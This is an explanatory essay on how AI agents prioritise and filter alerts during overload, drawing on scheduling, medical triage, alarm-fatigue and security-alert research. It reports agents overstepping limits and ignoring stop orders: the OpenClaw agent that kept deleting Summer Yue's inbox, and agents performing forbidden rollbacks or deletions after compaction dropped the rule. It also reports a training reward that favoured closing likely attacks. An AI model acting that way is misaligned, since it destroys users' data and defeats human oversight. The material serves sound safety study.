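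Suppose alert A causes 10 units of harm for each minute it is unresolved and takes 5 minutes to handle, while alert B causes 6 units a minute and takes 1 minute. If the agent handles A first, A causes 10 × 5 = 50 units of harm. B isn't finished until minute 6, so it causes 6 × 6 = 36, and the total is 86. If the agent handles B first, B causes 6 and A causes 10 × 6 = 60, for a total of 66. Ranking by severity alone would put A first, but the rule correctly puts B first, because B scores 6 ÷ 1 = 6 and A scores 10 ÷ 5 = 2.

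To prove the rule, take any two neighbouring events in the queue, A and B. Putting A first makes B wait an extra t_A minutes, which costs c_B × t_A. Putting B first makes A wait an extra t_B minutes, which costs c_A × t_B. Their order doesn't change how long any other event waits. A should therefore go first only if c_A × t_B is larger than c_B × t_A, or equivalently, if c_A/t_A is larger than c_B/t_B. Any queue that breaks the rule contains a neighbouring pair that the agent could swap to save money.

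This only works if the agent estimates the harm of delay correctly, which it can't always do from the alert alone. If fixing the failed storage unit clears 250 other alerts, leaving it for another minute does as much harm as leaving all 250. An agent that scores each alert separately would rate the harm from each timed-out server as modest and never add up the total.

The rule also breaks down in several situations that are common in a surge.

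Suppose A has a hard deadline and is worthless unless the agent finishes it within five minutes. If the agent follows the rule and does B first, it finishes A at minute 6 and gets no value from it.

**Unknown durations.** An agent can use average durations to decide what to handle first if it knows the average for each type of alert and finishes whatever it starts. But investigating a strange login might take two minutes or two hours, and the agent may have to start the investigation to find out. An agent in this situation needs a limit on how long it works on one event before returning it to the queue.

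**Worsening cases.** A disk that is filling up does no harm for 20 minutes and then stops the shop. An agent that ranks events by their current harm will score the warning zero until it's too late. Medical triage has the same problem, so Lerner and colleagues want rescuers to keep reassessing patients, although each reassessment takes time from another patient.

**Starvation.** During the surge, three alerts arrive for every one the agent can handle. If a third of them outrank the disk warnings, they use all the agent's capacity, and it won't open a disk warning until the surge ends.

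### Ordering by deadline

Deadlines break the rule, but sorting by deadline can also fail when load is high. Adnan, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026), in *Cascade*, tested this for servers that run language models, where each request has a target for how soon the first word of the reply must appear. They replayed recorded production traffic, mostly in a simulator they had calibrated on real hardware. At high load, serving the earliest deadline first missed more than 80% of the targets, as did serving requests in order of arrival.

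Handling requests in order of deadline works well while there is enough capacity for all of them. In overload, the front of the queue fills with requests that have almost run out of time. The server finishes many of these slightly too late, while the requests behind them, which still had time, run out too.

Sorting by spare time (the time left before the deadline minus the time the work will take) can be just as bad. In an example from Adnan and colleagues, 10 long requests take 6 seconds each, 60 short ones take 0.1 seconds each, and all are due in 9 seconds. The long ones go first because they have 3 seconds to spare, while the short ones have 8.9. The first long request finishes at 6 seconds and the second at 12, so every request after the first misses its deadline. If the short requests go first, all 60 finish within 6 seconds and only the 10 long ones miss.

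When every event has the same cost, the c/t rule puts the shortest first. In the simulations, shortest-first did much better than deadline order on the overall count, but at the expense of long requests. On traffic from automated programs, it missed few targets for short requests and nearly all of them for long ones. With Llama-3-405B, a large open model, favouring short requests met 83.4% of targets for prompts under about 1,000 tokens, compared with 62.8% when the server sorted by spare time. For prompts of 16,000 to 64,000 tokens, favouring short requests met 16.3% of targets, compared with 34.2% when sorting by spare time.

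A single success rate hides this, because short requests dominate the count. Adnan and colleagues therefore split requests into six classes by length and calculate

J = (ΣA)² / (n · ΣA²)

where A is the share of targets met in each class and n is the number of classes. J is 1 if every class does equally well. If three of the six classes always met their targets and the other three never did, J would be 0.5.

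Long requests tend to come from coding assistants and other agents that carry a long history, which could include the shop's own agent. After an hour on the storage fault, the agent's requests would be very long, and a server that favours short requests would keep it waiting while answering people's quick questions.

CASCADE, built by Adnan and colleagues, compromises by sorting requests by spare time but adding a penalty for length that grows with the backlog. It also moves a request back if the work ahead of it would make it late anyway, but it checks the request again on every cycle and never drops it. This resembles SALT's grey category, which is rechecked as resources free up. In a test with Llama-3-70B, the length penalty cut missed targets from 41.1% to 24.3%, and moving back requests that would be late anyway lowered that only slightly further, to 24.0%.

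The simulations are a related test, but they leave out the hardest part of the shop's problem, which is that an agent on alert duty has to work out for itself which alerts matter. In the simulations, every target counts equally, and the system predicts how long the initial processing of each request will take.

### Language models as triagers

In the largest test of that kind of judgement, *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?*, Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues (2026) gave seven models the records of 39,375 emergency patients at a hospital in Thessaloniki, Greece. The records included age, symptoms and usually vital signs. The models assigned each patient one of five urgency levels, and the researchers compared these with the levels that 25 physicians had assigned at the time.

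In the table, kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and large disagreements lower it more than small ones. The last column shows how much more urgent each model's ratings were than the physicians', on average.

| Model | Kappa | Exact agreement | Lean towards urgency, in levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 0.467 | 59.4% | 0.22 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 0.465 | 43.6% | 0.38 |
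| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.402 | 48.0% | 0.46 |
| Qwen 3 | 0.304 | 36.7% | 0.67 |
| Grok 4.0 | 0.261 | 34.2% | 0.74 |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 0.258 | 39.5% | 0.26 |
| GPT-5 Instant | 0.176 | 40.1% | 0.15 |

All seven models over-triaged on average, but an average can hide many under-triaged cases, and Nedos and colleagues don't give under-triage rates for the five levels. Their closest figures are for a separate question, whether the patient needed a hospital bed. GPT-5 Instant identified fewer than 25% of the patients whom the physicians admitted, although its ratings on the five-level scale were slightly too urgent on average. Claude Sonnet 4 identified about 75% and Qwen 3 about 79%, but Qwen 3 also flagged for admission about 43% of the patients whom the physicians sent home.

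The study didn't follow the patients afterwards, so the models may have been right in some of the cases where they disagreed with the physicians. The models also date from 2025, and current ones may well agree with physicians more often.

*Syn-STARTS* (Hagiwara, Nonaka and colleagues, 2025) tested models on START. A language model wrote 2,000 short descriptions of casualties, 500 for each colour, and a program checked that each description led to the right colour. On balanced sets of 200 of these cases, Claude Opus 4 was right 92% of the time, GPT-4 82% and Mistral 7B, a small open model, 22%. On 54 cases that people had compiled from training materials, Claude Opus 4 was right only 66% of the time. The generated cases may be easier than real descriptions because they state the relevant vital signs very plainly.

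Neither study had a model choose between two patients. The prompt in *Syn-STARTS* defines the lowest category partly by the level of care available but doesn't say how much care is available. Hagiwara and colleagues acknowledge that their cases are static and independent, whereas real casualties come from a single incident that is still unfolding.

Accuracy on single cases can understate or overstate how well a model prioritizes patients. A model that moved every patient up one level, except those already at the top, would agree with the physicians only on the most urgent cases, yet it would put patients in nearly the right order, mixing up only the top two levels. Another model could agree with the physicians 90% of the time and make all its mistakes on the few patients who can't wait. Colour categories also don't determine the order of cases within each colour. If an agent marks 40 alerts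 red, it still has to choose which to open first, and Lerner and colleagues note that most triage systems don't rank patients within a category.

Triage itself also takes time. The Sacco Triage Method computes a numerical score for each patient and takes resources into account. Its developers estimated that it takes 45 seconds per patient, against 30 for START, so one rescuer would need 25 more minutes to triage 100 casualties. Their simulations still favoured the method, although the same panel of experts had helped to build it and to judge it. A model that reasons at length about each alert faces the same trade-off between care and speed.

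A judgement that is sound for one event alone can also be wrong when that event is in a queue. When Adnan and colleagues sorted requests by spare time alone, between 38% and 54% of the requests that missed their targets had time to spare when they arrived, depending on the model. The estimate for each request was reasonable, but it ignored the work already ahead of that request. A comparable test of a language model's triage would need to limit the ambulances, beds or minutes available and score all the model's choices together.

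### Who loses out

Both SALT and the c/t rule maximise a total, and some people object to that even when the total is right. A grey patient wants to live as much as a red one and has done nothing to deserve a worse place in the queue. A crew that leaves the grey patient because two others are quicker to save seems to treat a life as a number to be added up, whereas a lottery would at least give everyone a chance of being treated.

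The usual reply is that nobody on the train knows beforehand which colour they'll be. Every passenger has a better chance of surviving under a procedure that saves 60 people than under one that saves 40, so they all have a reason to agree to it in advance, including those who turn out to be grey. Treating people in order of arrival also favours some passengers, namely whoever was nearest to the ambulance. Suda and colleagues mention a survey in which the British public supported hospital triage by chance of survival and other factors during the COVID-19 pandemic. This suggests that many people find the reasoning acceptable, though public support doesn't make a policy fair.

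The reply is much weaker when people can tell in advance that they'll lose. Someone with a serious chronic illness may know that any ranking by survival chances will put them near the bottom. If a server handles short requests first, people who send long ones lose in every surge, so their own chances give them no reason to accept the policy. Agents will often face this problem because they deal with the same customers and the same kinds of event repeatedly. If a small customer's problems are always slow to fix and never cost the shop much, the c/t rule will put that customer last every time.

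One compromise is to reserve part of the agent's capacity for whatever has waited longest, though this reduces the total number of requests handled on time. In the Llama-3-405B figures, sorting by spare time met the targets of 18 more out of every hundred long requests than favouring short requests did, but 21 fewer out of every hundred short requests, and short requests are usually far more numerous. The agent's operators need to decide before a surge how much of the total to give up.

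## Filtering false alarms without missing real ones

Almost all of the shop's 300 alerts need no separate action, because repairing the storage unit will clear them. An agent that closed them quickly would have far fewer left to rank. But it might also close the login alert, and usually nobody checks a closed alert again. Hospitals have struggled with this trade-off for decades, and in 2026 researchers measured it in language models that filter security alerts.

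### Alarms in intensive care

Bedside monitors sound an alarm whenever a patient's heart rate, breathing, blood pressure or blood oxygen crosses a set limit. Estimates of the number of alarms vary widely. *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* (Lu, Kuo and colleagues, 2024) cites 950 to 987 per patient per day, or about 40 an hour. *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses* (Lewandowska, Weisbrot and colleagues, 2020) gives 150 to 400 per patient per nursing shift, while *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* gives the same range per patient per day. Since a day has two or three shifts, the per-shift figure implies two to three times as many alarms.

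Sources also disagree about what a false alarm is. The 86% to 99.5% in *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* refers to "false" alarms. Lewandowska and colleagues give 85% to 99% for alarms that are false or clinically insignificant. Klopfenstein, Flint and colleagues (2025) put the share of actionable alarms at under 23% in *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets*. When labelling their own hospital's records, they count an alarm as actionable only if staff then treat the patient to stop a deterioration. Checking on the patient or refitting a loose sensor doesn't count.

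Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015), in *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, also counted alarms as actionable if they led to a bedside consultation, or if staff missed or misread them but should have acted. Even so, only 12.9% of alarms in a children's intensive care unit were actionable, and 1.0% on a general ward. In the intensive care unit, 75.6% of alarms were valid, meaning that the monitor had measured the patient correctly, so most alarms there accurately reported something that needed no action.

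The shop's alerts are like that too. The servers really are timing out, so a filter that removed only mistaken alerts would leave nearly all of them in place.

Bonafide and colleagues filmed 40 patients and their 36 nurses for 210 hours. They timed how long a nurse took to enter the room, or look in through a door or window, after a potentially serious alarm. They compared these times with the number of alarms needing no action that the same patient had set off in the previous two hours. Times in the table are in minutes.

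| Alarms needing no action in the last two hours | Intensive care, modelled response | Ward, modelled response | Ward, half answered within | Ward, three quarters answered within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 2.8 | 7.7 | 9.8 | 17.8 |
| 30–79 | 5.3 | 11.5 | 11.6 | 22.4 |
| 80 or more | 8.5 | 15.6 | 8.3 | 57.6 |

The modelled times double on the ward and triple in intensive care. The raw ward figures are odder. After 80 or more alarms, nurses answered half of the new ones as fast as ever, but a quarter waited nearly an hour or longer. (That row rests on 58 alarms.)

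*The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms* (Joshi, van de Mortel and colleagues, 2017) reports 5,967 critical alarms in 2,369 hours of monitoring ten babies in a Dutch neonatal unit. When no nurse was already in the room, one came within 90 seconds for only 26% of alarms, after a median of 55 seconds. This is probably less worrying than it sounds, because the median low-oxygen alarm lasted ten seconds, too short for a nurse to get there. Nurses also received every critical alarm on a handheld device and could check the baby's readings from outside the room, so a missing visit doesn't mean that the nurse ignored the alarm.

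### Why nurses respond slowly

Alarm fatigue is the usual name for slower or missing responses among people exposed to many alarms that need no action. The name suggests desensitisation: after hundreds of alarms, nurses notice them less and react more slowly even to those that matter. But a slow response could also be a reasonable one. Going to the bedside means leaving other work, so it is worth going only if

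p × B > C

where p is the chance that the alarm needs action, B is the harm that going would prevent, and C is the cost of leaving the other work. If p falls from 12.9% to 1.0%, B has to be 13 times as large to justify the same trip. Or the nurse may simply be busy with someone else.

The 2015 results fit all of these explanations. Eighty alarms that needed no action may dull a nurse's attention, but they also take up time and are good evidence that the next alarm will need no action. The study was too small to adjust for workload or for how ill the patients were. Comparing the two units doesn't show which explanation is right either. Nurses responded faster in intensive care, where alarms were more often actionable, but they also had only one or two patients each, compared with two to four on the ward.

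A larger study that Bonafide's group published in 2017 covered 551 hours of video, with 100 patients and 38 nurses. According to Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's own summary, *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?*, nurses took seven minutes on average to respond, but under one minute when the alarm was actionable. If they had become less attentive to all alarms, they shouldn't have been so much faster to respond to the actionable ones. Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) gives response times of 5.3 minutes for children on the complex care service and 11.1 minutes for others. Joshi and colleagues similarly found that nurses were more likely to respond for acutely ill babies than for those with chronic lung disease.

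This should be discounted a little, because an alarm is more likely to lead to treatment, and so to count as actionable, if the nurse arrives while something is still wrong. The group's 2015 definition partly guards against that by including alarms that staff should have acted on but missed.

Lack of time also matters. Nurses with only one patient responded faster in the 2017 study, and the Dutch nurses thought they were slower when caring for another baby or preparing medicines, although they didn't feel they got more alarms in a shift than they could handle. Desensitisation has the weakest support. Responses slowed a little with each hour of a shift, but ordinary tiredness could explain that. Nurses with under a year's experience responded faster, but this could be because more experienced nurses had learned which alarms needed a quick response. A trial that removed needless alarms and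 changed nothing else would help test for desensitisation, but Klopfenstein and colleagues say it is still unknown whether reducing needless alarms reduces alarm fatigue.

A policy that makes sense on average can still lead to deaths. Lewandowska and colleagues cite 98 incidents in the United States between January 2009 and June 2012 in which staff responded wrongly or late to an alarm, 80 of which ended in a patient's death.

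### A language model as the filter

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) tested filters for security alerts in a simulated company with 200 employees, 343 devices and about 415,000 logged events a day. The simulator was modelled on Google's published descriptions of its own systems. It mixed 26 types of attack with harmless activity that resembles them, such as nightly backups and engineers dealing with an emergency.

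A security team can read only so many alerts, so Canale mainly measured recall (the share of attacks found) within a budget of ten false alarms a day. Matching events against known bad patterns found 73% of attacks but raised 4,640 false alarms a day, and within the budget it found none. A better method kept a risk score, r, for each person, device and service, and updated it with every suspicious signal:

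r ← 1 − (1 − r)(1 − w), with w = s / (1 + f/10)

Here, s is the strength of the signal and f is the number of times a day its rule fires. Two signals with a weight of 0.5 each bring the risk to 0.75. A rule that fires 90 times a day keeps a tenth of its original weight. This method found 49% of attacks within the budget, compared with 10% for a version with a milder discount.

The discount is the nurses' reasonable response written as a formula, and it has the same weakness even though a formula can't get tired. When the company installed 300 harmless new programs a day, the signal "new program" lost nearly all its weight, and recall for attacks that used new malicious programs fell from 70% to 5%.

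Canale then had language models read each remaining alert, with up to 25 of the events behind it, and close the alerts they judged harmless. The alerts covered 39 attacks. An attack counts as erased if the model closed every alert about it.

| Filter | False alarms a day | Attacks erased, of 39 |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 32.7 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | 2.7 | 17 |
| Flash-lite, allowed to close only some alerts | 7.3 | 11 |
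| Gemini 4 | 3.3 | 12 |
| Gemini 4 with tools to investigate | 9.3 | 9 |

The two models working without tools or limits removed about 90% of the false alarms, but also removed 31% to 44% of the attacks. Every event cited in their answers was in the evidence, so they misjudged real evidence.

The value of such a filter depends on how overloaded the staff are. Suppose 10 of 1,000 alerts are real, and a filter removes 90% of the false alerts and 35% of the real ones. That leaves 99 false alerts and, on average, 6.5 real ones. If the staff have time for 100 alerts and open them at random, they find about one real alert without the filter and about six with it. If they have time for all 1,000, they find all ten without the filter and 6.5 with it. The filter makes no difference on average when they have time for 650. In general, it helps when the share of alerts the staff can read is smaller than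 the share of real alerts it keeps. If the staff open the most suspicious alerts first, the break-even number is lower.

The comparison makes the filter look slightly better than it is, because an unread alert stays in the backlog and somebody may open it after the surge. The average is also a poor guide for the shop, which has only two vital alerts. If each had a 35% chance of being closed, independently of the other, the agent would lose at least one 58% of the time.

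These results come from one author's simulation, and the models were tested on a single two-day run. The simulated company has about 49 attacks a day, far more than a real company of its size would. Its logs are also complete, so Canale regards the good results as best cases. On real login records from one source, Los Alamos National Laboratory, the methods found the test intruders within the budget only once. The models erased attacks even under favourable conditions, so that failure is harder to attribute to the simulator.

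### Training a model to close alerts

Canale also trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, for the same job. It first learned from 1,208 labelled alerts. Then came GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that has the model answer the same alert several times, scores each answer, and shifts the model towards answers that beat the group's average. The main part of the score was:

| Model's verdict | If the alert is an attack | If it is a false alarm |
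|---|---|---|
| Close it | −1 | +1 |
| Send it for review | +0.5 | 0 |
| Call it malicious | +1 | −0.5 |

If an alert has probability p of being an attack, closing it earns an average reward of (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p, and sending it for review earns an average of 0.5p. Closing has the higher average reward whenever p is below 0.4. The reward therefore favours closing an alert that has a 39% chance of being an attack, which no security team would want.

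In a single run, GRPO reduced the share of attack alerts the model wrongly closed from 27% to 16% on attack types it had seen in training. Canale then repeated the training with ten attack types left out. The model wrongly closed 36% of alerts from those types before GRPO and between 43% and 86% after it, across six runs. Wrongful closures of alerts from familiar attacks also rose, from 11% to between 14% and 34%. A second round of ordinary supervised training reduced wrongful closures to 13% for the unseen types and 2% for the familiar ones, while the model closed just as many false alarms as before.

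Canale suspects that the model learned the incentive in the table, and that detection of unseen attacks suffered most because they looked least like attacks to the model. This is plausible but untested. Multiplying the penalty for closing an attack by five should have lowered the threshold from 0.4 to about 0.15, but the results were mixed. GRPO rescales the scores within each group of answers. If a group contains only closures and reviews, the model learns which did better but not by how much, so a heavier penalty has no effect there.

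Each run also used few updates, and all the alerts came from the same simulator. Still, the result went the same way all six times, and a developer who had tested only on familiar attacks could have mistaken the first run for a success.

### Limits on what the model may close

Ordinary code can limit in advance which alerts a model can close. In Canale's complete pipeline, rare and severe signals go straight to human analysts, as does any alert with a risk score of 0.9 or more. Gemini 4 processes the rest and can close an alert only if it classifies the alert as harmless with a stated confidence of at least 0.9.

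Across three simulated two-day periods, the detectors found 127 of 209 attacks. The analysts would have received 102 of those 127 regardless of what Gemini 4 decided. It erased none of the other 25 and cut false alarms from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. In three new periods, it erased 4 of the 23 attacks that depended on its decision.

The limits were only partly responsible. Gemini 4 closed 109 alerts that showed traces of an attack, but each of those attacks had another alert open. The improved detectors linked related people, machines and services, so one attack tended to raise several alerts. In one of the test periods, Gemini 4 left at least one alert open for 37% of all attacks with the earlier detectors and 67% with the improved ones, at the same rate of false alarms. Requiring high confidence and low risk before closing an alert kept only four attacks from being missed over the three periods,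 and it added 2.5 false alarms a day.

A confidence threshold is also useless if the model always outputs the same confidence. The small trained model gave 0.9 for every answer because its training examples all did. After one round of supervised training, it discarded 15 of the 25 attacks left for it to judge.

This design could filter out the shop's login alert because no other alerts back it up, unless the operators had listed unknown logins to the payments database among the severe signals.

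### Queue, drop or shed

Canale also replayed events faster than the detectors could process them and compared three ways to handle the excess. Queuing the events missed no attacks but delayed detection by hours or days. Dropping whatever didn't fit kept the delay to about a minute but missed attacks in proportion to the events dropped. The third method, load shedding, refused only performance records. These made up 14% of events and added nothing measurable to detection, so refusing them didn't measurably reduce recall.

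Shedding 14% only helps with a small overload, though. The detectors can keep up as long as the remaining 86% fits within their capacity, so arrivals can be at most 1/0.86, or about 1.16, times capacity. In the shop's surge, 30 alerts arrive each minute, three times the agent's capacity of ten, and shedding 14% would still leave about 26.

The comparison used ordinary detection programs and a modelled queue, and nobody appears to have repeated it with a language-model agent. An agent would also have to know before the surge begins which category is worthless. Canale could measure that because the simulator labels every attack.

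### Agents that investigate each alert

Canale's models mostly judged evidence that a program had collected for them. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, built ALERT-BENCH to test agents that search for their own. Each investigation starts with one alert and access to four days of recorded logs from a test network under attack, and ends with the agent dismissing the alert or escalating it to an analyst. Of the 1,247 alerts, 225 came from the attack. Tsegai and colleagues compared five common methods, all using GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025. (The counts for ReAct and self-refine follow from the published totals.)

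| Method | How it works | Attack alerts missed, of 225 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | Up to three searches, then a decision | 91 |
| ReAct | Up to five searches, each guided by the last result | 116 |
| Self-consistency | Three ReAct investigations and a majority vote | 122 |
| Self-refine | Reviews its own decision and may change it | 115 |
| Chain-of-verification | Answers its own checking questions, then may change its decision | 158 |

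The simplest of the five methods missed the fewest real alarms, but it still missed 40% of them. It used about 5,000 tokens per alert, compared with 33,000 for chain-of-verification, the worst of the five.

Many of the errors followed empty searches. When ReAct's searches returned no records, it dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts, compared with 30.3% when at least one search found something. An empty result may only mean that the agent searched for the wrong thing, but none of the methods checked for that. Dismissing alerts after empty searches did almost no damage when the alerts were harmless, so if most alerts are harmless, it could easily be mistaken for good judgement.

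Reviewing decisions in the same context introduced more errors than it fixed. Self-refine corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 right ones wrong, while chain-of-verification corrected 25 and made 132 wrong. Four of the five methods also found fewer records, on average, before dismissing an alert than before escalating one, even though nobody checks dismissals.

The methods missed different attacks. Together, the five methods caught 199 of the 225 attack alerts, and they unanimously dismissed 879 of the 1,022 harmless ones. An agent that escalated an alert whenever any method did would have caught 88% of the attack alerts, but it would have sent 27% of all alerts to analysts, while no single method sent more than 14%.

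Tsegai and colleagues then designed AIDA, which divides the work among several roles. One model investigates and commits to a verdict. Another challenges the verdict without seeing the reasoning behind it, and a third decides or asks for more evidence. AIDA can dismiss an alert only if it finds positive evidence that the activity is harmless or searches thoroughly enough to justify closing the alert. It missed 7 of the 225 attack alerts (3.1%) and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts.

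The improvement is large, but the sample makes it hard to interpret. Two web-server rules produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts, and no harmless alert in the sample came from either rule. A program that escalated only the alerts from those two rules would have missed five attack alerts and raised no false alarms, a better result than AIDA's. Nobody could have known this pattern in advance, but an agent that saw all the alerts together might have noticed it. On a second recording with more varied attacks, AIDA missed one of 20.

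AIDA's speed and token use would also matter in a surge. It takes 12.7 seconds per alert, so working through the shop's 300 alerts one at a time would take over an hour. In a smaller experiment on 300 alerts, the investigating role alone caught as many attacks as the full design, 50 of 54, with less than a fifth of the tokens. Adding the other roles reduced false escalations from five to one. An overloaded agent might do better to use only the investigating role and accept the four extra false escalations, provided that the analysts aren't overloaded as well.

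### Do agents get alarm fatigue?

Fatigue can't explain the failures in these two studies, because every alert started in a fresh context. An agent can miss a third of attacks even when it has seen no earlier false alarms. When Canale ran flash-lite a second time on the same 169 alerts, the model repeated its first verdict on every one.

No published experiment appears to have tested directly whether a long run of false alarms makes an agent more likely to dismiss the next real one. In the closest study, *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) asked 12 models to make yes-or-no judgements in code review, content moderation and nutrition. Each item came either in a new conversation or after earlier items whose answers were mostly "yes" or mostly "no". Over about 84,000 calls, the history changed the probability of a "no" by around five percentage points on average. The effect was roughly twice as large for items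 on which a model was already unsure.

If an agent that had just closed 200 alerts became five percentage points more likely to close the next one, it would lose about one more real alert in every 20. That is small compared with the 31% to 44% that Canale's models erased with no history. But an agent's judgement matters most in doubtful cases, and Temkit's items weren't alarms, so none of them was a rare emergency after a long quiet stretch.

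*Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (Mao, 2026) tested three small open models with a tool that failed at rates from one call in five to one in 10,000. When the models had to explain each failure immediately, their explanations were longest at one failure in 20 calls, averaging 28 words, and settled at 17 to 19 words for the rarest failures. The study measured how much the models wrote about a failure, so it gives little evidence of whether they would have noticed one among false alarms.

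A harness could keep earlier alerts from influencing the agent by opening each alert in a new context. The shop's agent then couldn't see that 250 of its alerts have the same cause. It also wouldn't know which alarms had meant nothing before, which is knowledge that nurses use well. If a disk warning has been harmless 200 times, the agent is right to take the next one less seriously. But if those 200 warnings also made it dismiss the login, that would be harmful alarm fatigue.

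## Safety rules lost when the agent's history is shortened

If the shop's agent keeps all its alerts in one session, the text eventually outgrows the context window and the harness has to shorten it. This may remove anything an engineer said earlier, including an instruction to ask before deleting.

### How compaction works

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has public code, which Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Context Compaction Theory*, use to describe compaction step by step:

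1. The harness keeps count of the tokens in the session and compares the total with a threshold set somewhat below the model's context window.
2. When the total passes the threshold, the harness sends the model the whole history with a fixed request to summarize it.
3. The summary replaces the history.
4. The agent continues from the summary, and new messages and tool results pile up after it.
5. At the next threshold the model summarizes again, and its material now includes the previous summary.

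Most popular agents work in much the same way, though some try a less demanding step before summarizing. Claude Code, for example, first compresses large tool results. After compaction, Codex displays a warning that repeated rounds can make the model less accurate.

The harness usually keeps the full history on disk, so it could write each new summary from the original. Tirmazi and colleagues calculate that, for a session of 800,000 tokens with Claude Fable 5, a single summary of 100,000 tokens would cost $13 and take about 26 minutes to write. Agents therefore build each summary from the previous one, and a rule that is left out once doesn't come back unless somebody repeats it.

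Compaction happens sooner during a surge. Suppose the shop's harness compacts at 160,000 tokens, each new alert adds 500 tokens to the agent's text, and handling an alert adds another 1,500. On a normal night, eight alerts arrive and eight are handled each minute, so the text grows by 16,000 tokens a minute and reaches the threshold in ten minutes. During the surge, 30 alerts arrive and the agent handles ten each minute, so the text grows by 30,000 tokens a minute and reaches the threshold in just over five minutes. A single large tool result, such as a full error log, can also push the session over the threshold. The summary must also cover 200 waiting alerts and several half-finished repairs, which leaves less room for the rule.

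No published study appears to have varied how fast events arrive and counted the safety rules an agent loses. The experiments on compaction are related, but they tested agents with long histories and no backlog of events.

### Why the task survives and the prohibition doesn't

A compaction prompt typically calls for the goal, the state of the work and the next steps, but not for prohibitions. *The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a simulated software failure. The operator told the agent to prepare a rollback (a return to the previous version) but not to carry it out, and to wait for the release owner if a preliminary check failed. After the check failed, the researchers replaced the history with a summary that included the goal of restoring the service, the failed check and the fact that a direct rollback was available, but left out the prohibition.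 The agent carried out the rollback. When the researchers changed the summary only by adding the prohibition, the agent asked the release owner for permission.

Everything in the first summary was true, so neither the agent nor a person skimming it would have had much reason to suspect that something was missing.

Rules that the agent has recently mentioned are more likely to survive. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a crude method that keeps only the five latest turns of a session. The method kept at most 0.4% of the instructions the researchers planted once at the start, but 17.5% of instructions from real software projects, because agents sometimes restated those while working. The shop's deletion rule is irrelevant until the disks fill up, so the agent may well go hours without mentioning it.

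### Summer Yue's inbox

Summer Yue works on safety and alignment in Meta's superintelligence team. In February 2026 she asked her OpenClaw agent, which ran on a Mac mini, to go through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She added "don't action until I tell you to", according to her post, quoted in Willison (2026). Goldman (2026) reports in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* that the same workflow had run for weeks on a test inbox.

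On the real inbox, which was much larger, the agent began deleting messages in bulk. Yue's screenshot shows that she asked what it was doing at 6:00 pm, told it not to do that at 6:01, and ordered it to stop at 6:02 and again at 6:03. The agent carried on, and she had to run to the computer because she couldn't stop it from her phone. Goldman writes that Yue lost her entire inbox, although one command in the screenshot targeted everything older than 15 February that wasn't on a "keep" list.

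Yue wrote that the size of the real inbox triggered compaction and that the agent lost her instruction in the process. Readers can't check this because neither account includes the summary, but her explanation fits the agent's weeks of success on an inbox that may never have been large enough to trigger compaction.

It doesn't explain why the agent ignored the later messages, which came after the instruction was lost. One guess is that the agent was partway through a series of commands and hadn't yet read those messages, since most agents take in nothing new during a turn.

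### How often agents break a rule after compaction

Wang and colleagues based an experiment on Yue's case. They asked an agent built on gpt-oss-120b, an open model, to suggest emails for deletion and not to act until told. Once the session passed 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted it. The agent then received a scripted message, such as "continue", that did not give it permission to delete anything. The agent deleted emails in 30 of the 100 sessions, always after compaction.

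The overall violation rate depends on how often the rule survives and on what the agent does in each case:

v = k · v_kept + (1 − k) · v_lost

Here, k is the share of summaries that keep the rule, and v_kept and v_lost are the violation rates with and without it. In the inbox experiment, 25 of the 100 summaries kept the rule (k = 25%). Deletions occurred in 2 of the 25 sessions that kept the rule (v_kept = 8%) and 28 of the 75 that lost it (v_lost = 37%).

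Estimates of k vary widely. Wang and colleagues planted 15 instructions in long chats, tool-using sessions and research sessions, and found that compaction preserved 17% of them on average. Many of the 15 concerned preferences or format, so the rate for safety rules alone may differ. GPT-5.4-mini kept from 7% to 98%, depending on the type of session and the compaction prompt.

Fewer rules survived when the history was longer. In the tool-using sessions, retention reached about 90% when the history was 10,000 tokens long and declined as it grew towards 100,000, while the summaries stayed about the same length. Compacting early therefore seems to lose fewer rules per round, but compacting every 10,000 tokens instead of every 100,000 takes roughly ten times as many rounds. If each round kept 90% of the rules, only 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, would survive ten rounds.

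Zerhoudi, Mitrović and Granitzer (2026), in *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory*, measured how many safety rules remain after repeated shortening. They took 20 real agent configuration files, which mix safety rules with commands, facts and preferences, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 halve them repeatedly using Claude Code's compaction prompt. The prompt told the model to keep every safety rule word for word, but 53% of the rules remained after one round and 10% after five. Each round after the first therefore kept, on average, about two thirds of the remaining rules. Three other models, given the same request, kept between 45% and 52% after one round.

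Part of this loss may come from the scoring, because Zerhoudi and colleagues cut off any summary over the length limit before they counted the rules. The figures also don't apply to a harness that resends its configuration file with every call, since compaction doesn't shorten that file.

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested whether agents break rules after their history is compacted. Each of the 1,323 simulated sessions ended with a request to do something forbidden, usually after the agent had received a rule against it and done some harmless work. None of the seven models broke the rule when the full history was present, but they broke it 30% of the time after one compaction. Models that had never received the rule did the forbidden thing 47% of the time, so one compaction removed well over half of the rule's effect.

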